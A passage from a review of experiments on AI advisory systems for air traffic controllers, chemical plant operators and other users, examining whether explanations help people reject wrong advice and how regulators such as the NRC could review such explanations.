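The experiment in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the explanation better, but the paper does not report any wrong advice. It tested ARTIMATION's green and red heat map of safe and unsafe routes with 11 experts and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The experts averaged 15 years of operational experience,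 and the students were in the last stage of their training.

In a simulator, an algorithm proposed solutions when aircraft were on course to come too close to each other. Each participant used two displays, in varying order: a "black box" display that showed only the proposed solution, and one that added a heat map. The researchers estimated mental workload from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their workload index divided the strength of a rhythm at the front of the head, which rises with mental effort, by the strength of another at the back, which falls with mental effort. A second EEG index compared the two sides of the front of the head to indicate whether a participant was drawn to the tool or put off by it. Participants also filled in questionnaires and gave interviews.

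| Measure | Result with the heat map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (EEG) | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool (questionnaire) | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance (EEG) | No significant difference | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on work performance (questionnaire) | No significant difference | 0.620 |

The two positive results are fragile. Testing four outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by luck. A common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.0125, which neither result meets. The display accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in the workload index, and most of the variation came from differences between people.

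Lower workload is also hard to interpret, because the heat map may have made the solution easier to understand or may have led controllers to examine it less. The two would look the same on an EEG. To tell them apart, Cartocci and colleagues would have needed to record how quickly and correctly the controllers resolved conflicts, preferably with some bad solutions among the good ones. They acknowledge that they have no such performance data.

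The experiment compared more explanation with less, because even the "black box" displayed the old and new routes, the instructions the controller should give, and the smallest distance there would be between the aircraft. Without seeing the heat map, a controller could still judge whether the solution kept the aircraft apart.

Students were more willing than experts to use the tool with either display, and they expected it to affect their work more. There was no sign in the questionnaires that the heat map affected the two groups differently, but with about ten people in each group, a difference could easily have gone undetected. In the interviews, experts ended up favouring the plain display and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide important information, while students liked the heat map's clarity.

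Some controllers, especially students, began to doubt their own solution when the algorithm proposed a different one. This doubt helps when the algorithm is right but leads to over-reliance when it is wrong, a risk that would be greatest for trainees.

Participants thought the heat map would be most useful for training and planning, when there is time to study it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a different AI agent. The agent's designers built a replay that links each conflict the agent detected to the strategy it chose and the changes it made. Instructors and controllers can step through the replay after an exercise, but the designers expect that this much detail would burden controllers in routine work. This is the designers' judgement, but users' views in the Toulouse experiment give it some support.

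### Advice that matches a controller's own style

Controllers often solve the same conflict in different ways, so they may refuse advice that is safe. The European project MUFASA tested this by replaying 16 controllers' own earlier solutions to them, disguised as a machine's advice. They accepted this advice more often, and more quickly, than advice that differed from their own solutions.

Its successor, MAHALO, used machine learning and added explanations. Westin, Borst and colleagues ran the main experiments, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, with 34 working-age controllers in Italy and Sweden who had up to 36 years of experience. The analysis covered 32 of them because the data for the other two were faulty. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled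 routine traffic and proposed a heading change whenever two aircraft were in conflict.

The proposals came from three sources. One imitated the individual controller, one imitated the group, and one ignored the controllers' habits and optimised the route. There were also three levels of explanation:

1. A line showing the proposed heading.
2. The line and a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict.
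3. The line, the diagram and a text stating the separation that the proposal aimed for.

Each controller completed 18 runs, covering all nine combinations in two traffic situations. They could accept a proposal, adjust the heading, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject a proposal outright.

More explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, it made controllers less favourable to the advice. Westin and colleagues suggest that once controllers could see the intended separation, they compared it with the margin they normally keep. In one Italian traffic situation with the fullest explanation, the controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised proposal typically left the separation as it was, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

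The disagreement was about preferences, since the optimised proposals aimed for between 6.6 and 10.7 nautical miles of separation and en-route controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart, or 1,000 feet vertically. Westin and colleagues report no deliberately unsafe proposals. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can help controllers notice when a proposal differs from their own approach, but it does not show that an explanation can help them notice a mistake.

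The effect of personal advice was inconsistent too. In one Swedish situation, controllers changed the separation by an average of 0.7 miles in personal proposals and 2.0 miles in optimised ones. In one Italian situation, the averages were 1.6 miles for personal proposals and 0.5 miles for optimised ones. The optimised proposals came earlier and used tighter margins in Italy than in Sweden.

The personal models were also rather rough. The researchers had too little data to train them properly, so they built each one from patterns in a controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn or the margin, and this inconsistency made their styles hard to copy.

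Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should aim for understanding, which may raise or lower acceptance. This seems right, and it means that a fall in acceptance is not by itself a bad result. Another MAHALO paper, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, is less clear on this point. It labels advice "Perfect AI" when it is well explained and matches the controller's approach, and describes such advice as "the right thing". But such advice could still be wrong, because the controller and the AI system could both overlook the same aircraft.

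### Controllers watching AI agents make poor decisions

Project Bluebird, the British project that produced the ethnography of air traffic controllers, has started to test displays for its own AI agents. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, plans the routes of several aircraft together. The display highlighted the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to a selected aircraft. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes.

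The agents sometimes controlled badly by professional standards, so this study contains poor decisions that nobody planted, and the controllers noticed several. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". They could see from the highlighting that the agent was too cautious, and why. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. The controllers recognised this as over-controlling but could not work out the reason.

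The controllers found Falcon harder to follow. Its complete plans were useful but required a lot of interpretation. Trust also depended on what the agents did over time. When an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, they became steadily more negative about it, as they do with their existing tools.

These findings are preliminary and include no numbers. No controllers watched the agents with the highlighting switched off, so experienced people might have spotted the same mistakes from the traffic alone. The controllers were also free to observe because they had no traffic of their own to manage. Still, the highlighted aircraft are a promising kind of explanation, because controllers can compare them with the traffic on the radar and with their own idea of which aircraft matter.

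### Students in a simulated chemical plant

Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin ran the largest of these experiments. It tested Mietkiewicz and colleagues' adviser for the nitrogen system and pressurised tank in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the 92 participants as mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some doctoral students, professors and others. They acted as operators after roughly an hour of preparation. The researchers divided them equally into four groups.

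| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each participant dealt with three faults, each for 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, automatic control of the tank pressure failed. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the participant had to switch to a backup. In the third, a temperature controller failed amid a flood of alarms, and a manual control did not work. The participant therefore had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating.

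Colouring the alarms made the clearest difference to the ratings. In the first fault, participants with white alarms rated the help they got in telling priorities apart at 2.8 out of 5 on average, while the other three groups averaged between 4.3 and 4.4. The AI made no significant difference to how people rated the written procedures. This is weak evidence about the AI's advice, because the question was about the procedures and some people in the AI group did not use them.

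Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 participants who had on-screen procedures, about half of whom also had AI support. Those with the AI responded to the fault and recovered from it faster, set the controls more accurately, triggered fewer alarms and reported a lower workload than those without it. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

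The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next, although the paper's summary describes the system as increasing it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers tested awareness during the task with different questions. They asked most participants which alarm to check first and why it had gone off, but they asked people with the AI about the software's suggestions, which they could understand without understanding the plant.

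Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested control values as optimal throughout and measured how far each participant departed from them. Larger departures went with slower recovery, which makes sense when the advice is good. But on this measure, a participant who rightly refused bad advice would have looked like a poor operator. The adviser's first diagnosis of the failed nitrogen supply can be wrong, so that fault might have offered a small test of how participants respond to bad advice, but an analysis that assumes optimal advice cannot use it.

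Good advice was also harder to follow when the participants were busy. During the alarm flood, accuracy fell and reported workload rose in the AI group. The suggested values for the cooling system kept changing, and people had to copy them by hand while dealing with other alarms. A better explanation would not have solved that problem, and reading it would have taken more time.

#### Why some participants ignored the advice

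Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) also report their observations from the sessions in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. Many people in the AI group preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through one. Several did not notice a new suggestion straight away, and others followed it but skipped important steps.

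Some participants tried to use the AI and the written procedure at once. The AI gave a shortened version of the relevant procedure, and the differences in presentation sometimes made the two seem to conflict. When that happened, participants stopped using the AI and trusted it less. Since the advice was right, this was under-reliance. In a real plant, however, a conflict between the advice and the procedure could be the first sign that the advice is wrong. Operators need to be able to tell a real conflict from a difference in wording, for example by seeing which step of the procedure a suggestion comes from.

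The sessions also show how much ordinary design can affect the results. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window because both buttons were blue. During the alarm flood, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none could ignore the other alarms. Such problems can hide the effect of an explanation, particularly in people who have just learned to use the simulator.

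### Nuclear procedures and licensed crews

Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and others in which 32 graduate students stood in for nuclear operators. The students had backgrounds similar to those of new operators and had to pass a qualification test first. They used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. With it, they made 25% fewer errors, took 25% less time and were 18% more accurate. The result is encouraging for Cho and Lee's display, which is meant to support the same decision, but licensed operators have practised these procedures for years and may have less to gain.

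*Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017), from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a prototype operator support system for the equipment that controls the volume and chemistry of a pressurised reactor's cooling water. Two three-person crews of licensed operators from a US utility used it in a full-scale simulator. The simulator had touchscreens instead of physical panels, so the researchers could switch between the existing analogue controls and a partly digital version with the prototype. The results were comments on style, operation and design.

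Testing complete crews in a full-scale simulator is about as realistic as a test can be without a real plant. A supervisor can question an operator's reasons, and the crew already knows the procedures. But two crews give at most two independent results for any one event. Two results can be enough to find problems with a display, but they are far too few to estimate how often crews would accept wrong advice.

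### Comparing the results

| Study | Participants | Was any advice wrong? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 airline pilots | Yes, one misleading recommendation | Airport chosen, decision time, interviews |
| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 experts and 10 student controllers | None reported | EEG, questionnaires, interviews |
| Westin and colleagues | 34 controllers | None reported, but some went against the controllers' preferences | Acceptance, changes to the advice, response time, ratings |
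| Procter and colleagues | Air traffic controllers | Yes, the agents made unplanned poor decisions | Comments while watching |
| Abbas and colleagues | 47 chemical engineering students | No, the analysis treated the advice as optimal | Speed, accuracy, workload, situational awareness |

In most of these studies, people judged the advice by comparing it with what they would have done themselves. Pilots used recommendations to confirm a plan they had already made, controllers moved proposals towards their usual margins, and many of the engineering students went back to the written procedure. The eight controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues described the same habit. Comparing advice in this way protects against wrong recommendations only if people form a view before seeing them, and the pilots who saw Hanover at the top of the list had less opportunity to do so.

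Results differ on whether explanations make people more favourable to AI advice. The heat map made controllers somewhat more willing to use the tool, while MAHALO's explanations had no overall effect and sometimes lowered agreement. These results can both be right, because willingness to use a tool in future is an opinion about the tool, while agreement concerns one proposal. The text in MAHALO also gave controllers a specific number to disagree with.

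Expertise probably matters, but the evidence is limited. Student controllers welcomed AI more than experts did. In the chemical plant study, participants who were more familiar with control rooms tended to rate the AI as more helpful. But among six participants whom Abbas and colleagues examined closely, the one most familiar with the industry relied on the written procedures. These results don't show whether experts are better at detecting wrong advice, but they suggest that experiments with students may overestimate how readily experienced operators would accept a new system.

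The benefits also depend on the type of task. Recommendations and hints saved pilots time after the engine failure, when they had several airports to compare, but not when the airport closed and they could take as long as they liked. In the chemical plant, the AI helped most while there was only one fault. Averaging over easy and difficult situations would hide these differences, and the difficult situations are the main reason for having an adviser.

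None of the five studies in the table compared how often professionals accepted the same wrong recommendation with and without an explanation. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but their pilots always saw the recommendation and the colours together. None of the five studies followed people through months of use, when they might learn where a system tends to fail or might stop checking it. The pilots also worked alone, so they had no colleague to ask about the traffic at Hanover.

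## Why explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice

Outside control rooms, researchers have often compared how people respond to the same wrong advice with and without an explanation. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations, including wrong ones. Later experiments suggest that this happens because people take fluent text as a sign of competence, look at the explanation instead of the evidence, and stick to the first answer they see. Time pressure makes these tendencies harder to resist.

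### More acceptance without better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 online participants judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All of them had bought or evaluated used cars, but none was a dealer. An AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications gave a verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, the separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

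| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All three | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The fullest display led to the most correct decisions but also the fewest refusals of wrong advice. Accepting every verdict would have scored 75%, so any display that made people accept more verdicts was likely to raise their scores. Out of 100 verdicts, people with the full display accepted about seven more right ones and two more wrong ones than people who saw only the verdict. The full display does more harm than the verdict alone if accepting a wrong verdict does more than about 3.6 times as much damage as refusing a right one.

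The written explanations clearly raised acceptance of right advice, but the small drop in refusals of wrong advice could be due to chance. The separate assessments significantly affected both outcomes.

Explanations typically improve accuracy slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis covering 7,706 participants, found that adding an explanation to AI advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. That would be about one percentage point in the used-car experiment. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 standard deviations and not significantly different from zero. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples. The meta-analysis covered only classification tasks and looked at overall accuracy, which does not show how often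 people accepted wrong advice.

### Fluent text taken as competence

Language models can write a convincing reason for almost any answer. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies showed that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 online participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. A language model gave them a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants who received explanations followed the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive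 explanations may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, but control room operators often don't get this feedback.

#### The drone experiment

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) compared a chat and a dashboard as ways of presenting the same evidence from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants had experience with AI but did not need any with drones. Each reviewed 20 alerts after the event. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six, and the researchers chose them so that its stated confidence did not indicate which ones it had got wrong.

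One group received no explanation. Another had a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The third could question a language model that drew on the same analyses. Participants made one decision before using the explanations and another afterwards.

| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
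| Switched to right advice after a wrong first judgement | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation, the dashboard and the conversation, helped people correct their own mistakes but also led them to give up right judgements. This happened most with the conversation, which participants rated as slightly more useful than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues think the conversation's coherent answers made people less likely to inspect the underlying data.

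The evidence against the dashboard is weaker than the third row suggests. If every decision was either to accept or to reject the software's verdict, the averages imply that people accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts with no explanation, 4.2 with the dashboard and 4.8 with the conversation. The third row counts only cases in which a person's initial answer was right, at most six per person. The study also reports only overall tests across the three groups, so the difference between the conversation and the dashboard is uncertain.

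#### Text that proposes a solution

Text that tells people what to do may also discourage them from checking further. In *Describe or Direct?*, O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues (2026) had 20 medical imaging students repair staff rosters with help from a language model that either described the problem or proposed a solution. Students trusted the proposals somewhat more and asked the model for new explanations less often, a median of 1.4 times per task instead of 2.0. The proposals may simply have been more useful. Students noticed some mistakes, but the researchers did not check the texts for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified.

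### Attention moved from the evidence to the explanation

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking glasses to measure where 16 hospital staff looked while reviewing a program's suggested changes to a shift plan. Twelve of the staff were ward managers or assistant ward managers, and four were nurses. Each person accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing".

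| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions and any explanations (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |

Both changes in viewing time were statistically significant, but the change in acceptance was not. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people used the explanation as reassurance and as a substitute for checking the plan. This is plausible, but the study is evidence only that an explanation shifts attention, not that it causes over-reliance. An extra line of text takes time to read, so the plan's share of viewing time could fall even if people checked it just as carefully, and the number of seconds they spent on the plan did not change reliably. The researchers also did not classify the suggestions as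 right or wrong, so it is unknown whether less checking would have mattered.

Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that comes closer to showing harm from explanations. People who could see how a model made its predictions were sometimes less likely to notice large errors, apparently because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

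Their own experiment had a similar result. When participants could see that the assessments from the photographs and the specifications agreed, they refused only 25% of wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5% when the display hid the agreement. The researchers had made the system equally accurate whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the verdict was right. Agreement often is evidence in daily life, so it was reasonable for participants to trust it. But the same habit would mislead an operator if two models reported a leak using data from the same faulty level transmitter.

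### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

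These were suggestions, so the experiment shows how strong an anchor can be even without an explanation. An explanation can strengthen the anchor by giving people reasons for an answer they already have in mind. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that when an AI system's decision was right but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the decision. The pilots who started from the Hanover recommendation likewise looked for objections mainly among the criteria on the screen.

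People who first work out what a task requires may be less likely to accept wrong advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a language model with planted errors. Those who relied on it too much often skipped this step and copied whole paragraphs, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully. This is a correlation, and careful people may differ in other ways.

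### Time pressure

People seem more likely to stick with whichever answer came first when they are short of time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments that suggest this. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people for their own answer first, and those with more time were more willing to change it to match the AI's. A rushed person may therefore hold on to wrong advice if they see it first, or to their own wrong answer if they give that first.

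These experiments varied the time available but not whether people received an explanation, so there is less evidence that a deadline makes explained advice more dangerous than unexplained advice. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or related biases in three of 11 studies of clinicians, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *MDEF-AI* lists time pressure, high system accuracy and prominent displays as the main causes of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. All three are likely in a control room with a good advisory system.

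Advice can still help people in a hurry. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. With an AI summary of the patient's data and an AI recommendation, the clinicians were more likely to decide correctly than without AI and took no longer, even though some recommendations were wrong.

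### When explanations helped people refuse

Some explanations reduce over-reliance. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants could see the error immediately when the path was drawn through a wall. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) reports a similar benefit in a more complicated task. Its 180 online participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Six charts showed the probe's planned speed, heating and other values, with dangerous ranges shaded. Participants made a decision, saw the AI system's recommendation and decided again. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

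Participants were correct about 70% of the time when they received only the AI's verdict. This rose to about 80% when they also received a one-sentence explanation, data on the weather and the probe's approach, or both. When the AI was wrong, the explanation cited two or three charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the AI's advice. These charts were on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by checking them. A real system would not reliably cite evidence that contradicts its own advice.

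Participants who saw the data about the situation deferred to the AI slightly less than those who saw only the explanation, and were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI failed. The results without an explanation came from the researchers' earlier experiments, which weakens comparisons with them.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found explanations from language models could increase reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* cites research in which causal explanations helped people recognise an unreliable system. It also notes that people are more likely to question a decision when its text and picture conflict.

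In most of these cases, people had a fact they could compare with the advice, as Fok and Weld would expect. The used-car explanations described how the system had reached its conclusion, but participants could not look up what a car was worth.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) provides a less certain example from security software. In this study, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged alerts with four kinds of explanation.

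| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with written reasons and other detail on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Counterfactuals let people test the system's logic, but they took the most effort. People read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The ranking is tentative because each participant judged only four alerts with each kind of explanation, no group went without an explanation, and Rajhans works for a security company. It also differs from Haag's finding that the type of explanation has no consistent effect.

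### From online tasks to trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the task and had little to lose. Operators have years of training, independent instruments and colleagues who may object, which should help them reject bad advice. But the radiologists showed that expertise alone is not reliable protection. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports that ten clinicians followed an AI system's predictions 86% of the time on average, and that the more experienced ones followed them more often. However, the wrong predictions seemed to involve harder cases, and ten people are too few to establish a trend.

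In most of these experiments, 25% to 40% of the advice was wrong, so participants had frequent reasons to be careful. An operator whose system is wrong once in several hundred recommendations has less reason to check any one of them. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how much operators over-rely on an accurate system.

The nurse-scheduling study involved professionals doing familiar work, but they were planning shifts rather than responding to a live disturbance. A ward manager can often correct a poor shift plan before it takes effect. The study's acceptance rates do not carry over to control rooms, but its finding that explanations redirect attention probably does, because that effect depends mainly on having text and evidence on the same screen.

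Trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In the drone experiment, people rated their trust almost the same with the dashboard (4.20) and the conversation (4.23), but how often they kept a correct judgement differed between the two. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that 24 had measured trust only by asking participants about it.

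### Remedies and their costs

General warnings seem to do little to stop people from accepting wrong advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an intervention that made people trust AI less as a source but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements. Designers can instead change what operators do or see when they decide.

#### Recording one's own judgement first

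In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's advice, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that in one-off decisions, such methods have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But the methods that worked best also tended to be the most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which three such methods failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

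Mastrianni and colleagues note that judging first can also make people less likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. If 95 of 100 recommendations are right and the method cuts acceptance of all advice by ten percentage points, operators refuse 9.5 more right recommendations and 0.5 more wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 19 times as much harm as refusing a right one. It is better to treat disagreement as a reason to check the advice than as a reason to refuse it. If the operator of the tank has selected "faulty transmitter" and the system then reports a leak, the next step is to read the second transmitter.

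#### Explanations on request

Rajhans's most accurate display hid the detail until someone asked for it. But interviews by Fennedy and colleagues suggest that people are unlikely to ask about advice they already agree with. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supportive explanations only when a user's trust is low. This might reduce under-reliance, but an operator who trusts the system too much would need contrary evidence instead.

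#### Options or information without a favourite

When an AI gives an explanation without a recommendation, people have no AI answer to anchor on, and they may also learn more. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which participants who received explanations without recommendations learned more about nutrition than participants who had no AI support. Showing recommendations after a decision produced no such gain.

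The drawback is that people lose the benefit of correct recommendations. In the trauma experiment, a summary of the patient's data with a recommendation significantly improved decisions compared with no AI, while the summary alone did not. But the two kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that adding a recommendation is better. Some clinicians liked having a recommendation to check their decision against, while others worried that it would bias them.

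#### Evidence against the advice

Showing contrary evidence addresses the problem most directly, but people have to understand what it means. In the used-car experiment, participants refused 46.7% of wrong verdicts when the display showed that the two assessments disagreed, and 46.2% when it hid the disagreement. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the disagreement and what it means for the system's reliability. Too much contrary evidence could also make people reject good advice. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the AI whether or not it was right.

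General signs of uncertainty can be even harder to use. Rollwagen and colleagues also showed hospital staff forecasts with a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was less certain. Many looked for the band's highest point instead of its width, even after reading a short note explaining it. The staff's average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and some asked what they should do with the information. An operator can act on a specific statement such as "Transmitter 2 is steady" but may not know what to do with a wide band around the leak probability.

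### Decisions due in seconds and in an hour

None of these experiments tested all four remedies with operators at both speeds, so the following choices are inferences from the results.

| Remedy | Due in seconds | Due in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Unsuitable, unless the operator made a plan beforehand | Suitable for important decisions |
| Explanation on request | Unsuitable, but useful for review afterwards | Suitable for detail |
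| Options without a favourite | Suitable only for a few familiar options | Suitable |
| Evidence against the advice | Suitable as one fact next to the recommendation | Suitable, with access to the readings |

When time is short, showing operators advice before or after they make their own judgement involves a trade-off. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure decided faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the recommendation first. If an air traffic controller has only seconds to prevent a conflict, the system could therefore show the recommendation immediately, along with any aircraft it would bring too close together. If the controller has no time to check even that, an explanation cannot help, and the organisation has to decide in advance whether the system is reliable enough to follow.

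A grid operator with an hour can write down a preferred plan, compare it with several others and ask for the reasons behind them. The tank is an intermediate case because its operator has 20 minutes. That operator can select a likely cause in a few seconds, see the advice beside both transmitter readings, and wait to read the written reasons until the cooling is secure.

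## Reviewing an explanation for adequacy

In an adequacy review, reviewers compare explanations with written criteria before or alongside tests with operators. Those tests are slow and expensive, and a careful reader can find some faults without them. Reviewers may notice that a screen omits a second transmitter or gives a confidence figure without a source, but they cannot tell from reading alone whether operators will refuse wrong advice.

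### Who reviews and what they need

Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use the agency's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700) to review how well a nuclear plant's screens, alarms and controls suit the people who use them. They can also apply the guidelines' criteria to a designer's style guide, which lets them find problems before any screen exists.

A plant or vendor can do the same kind of review itself. The reviewers should include an operator who did not help design the system, an instrument engineer who knows how readings go wrong, and someone who can test the AI model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that authorities decide early what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need. A plant that buys its advisory system should decide this before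 signing the contract, because the vendor may not otherwise let reviewers run the model.

For each case, the reviewers need:

- the screen exactly as the operator would see it, with any further layers
- the plant readings at that moment, including those the AI system does not receive
- the conditions in which the developers trained and tested the model
- the results of accuracy tests on the explanation and the stated confidence
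- the procedure the operator would follow and the time available

As in accuracy tests, reviewers should list the facts an explanation ought to include before they read it. Reviewing cases in pairs also helps. In the tank example, the line leaks in one case and transmitter 1 has failed in the other, but the AI system receives the same readings in both. If the two screens are identical, an operator can't use them to tell a leak from a faulty transmitter.

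Two reviewers should judge each explanation separately, but simple agreement between them can be misleading. If each passes 90% of explanations regardless of quality, they will agree by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree in 85% of cases and would agree in 82% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers need clearer criteria before anyone relies on their verdicts.

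### The NRC's criteria

Nine guidelines in Revision 3 of NUREG-0700 (July 2020) directly concern explanations. Two cover automation in general, and the other seven cover "computerized operator support systems", which analyse the state of the plant and may recommend actions. All nine are review criteria, not requirements, so NRC staff may accept a design that departs from them. Only laws, regulations, licences and orders bind a plant.

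The seven guidelines on support systems come from a 1994 report. Such systems then usually consisted of rules written by experts, and several of the criteria assume that a screen can list those rules. A model that learns from data may instead have millions of numerical parameters. The nine guidelines do not cover such models, so the last column below is a suggestion for applying the guidelines to them.

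| Guideline | What the reviewer looks for | What could satisfy it for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
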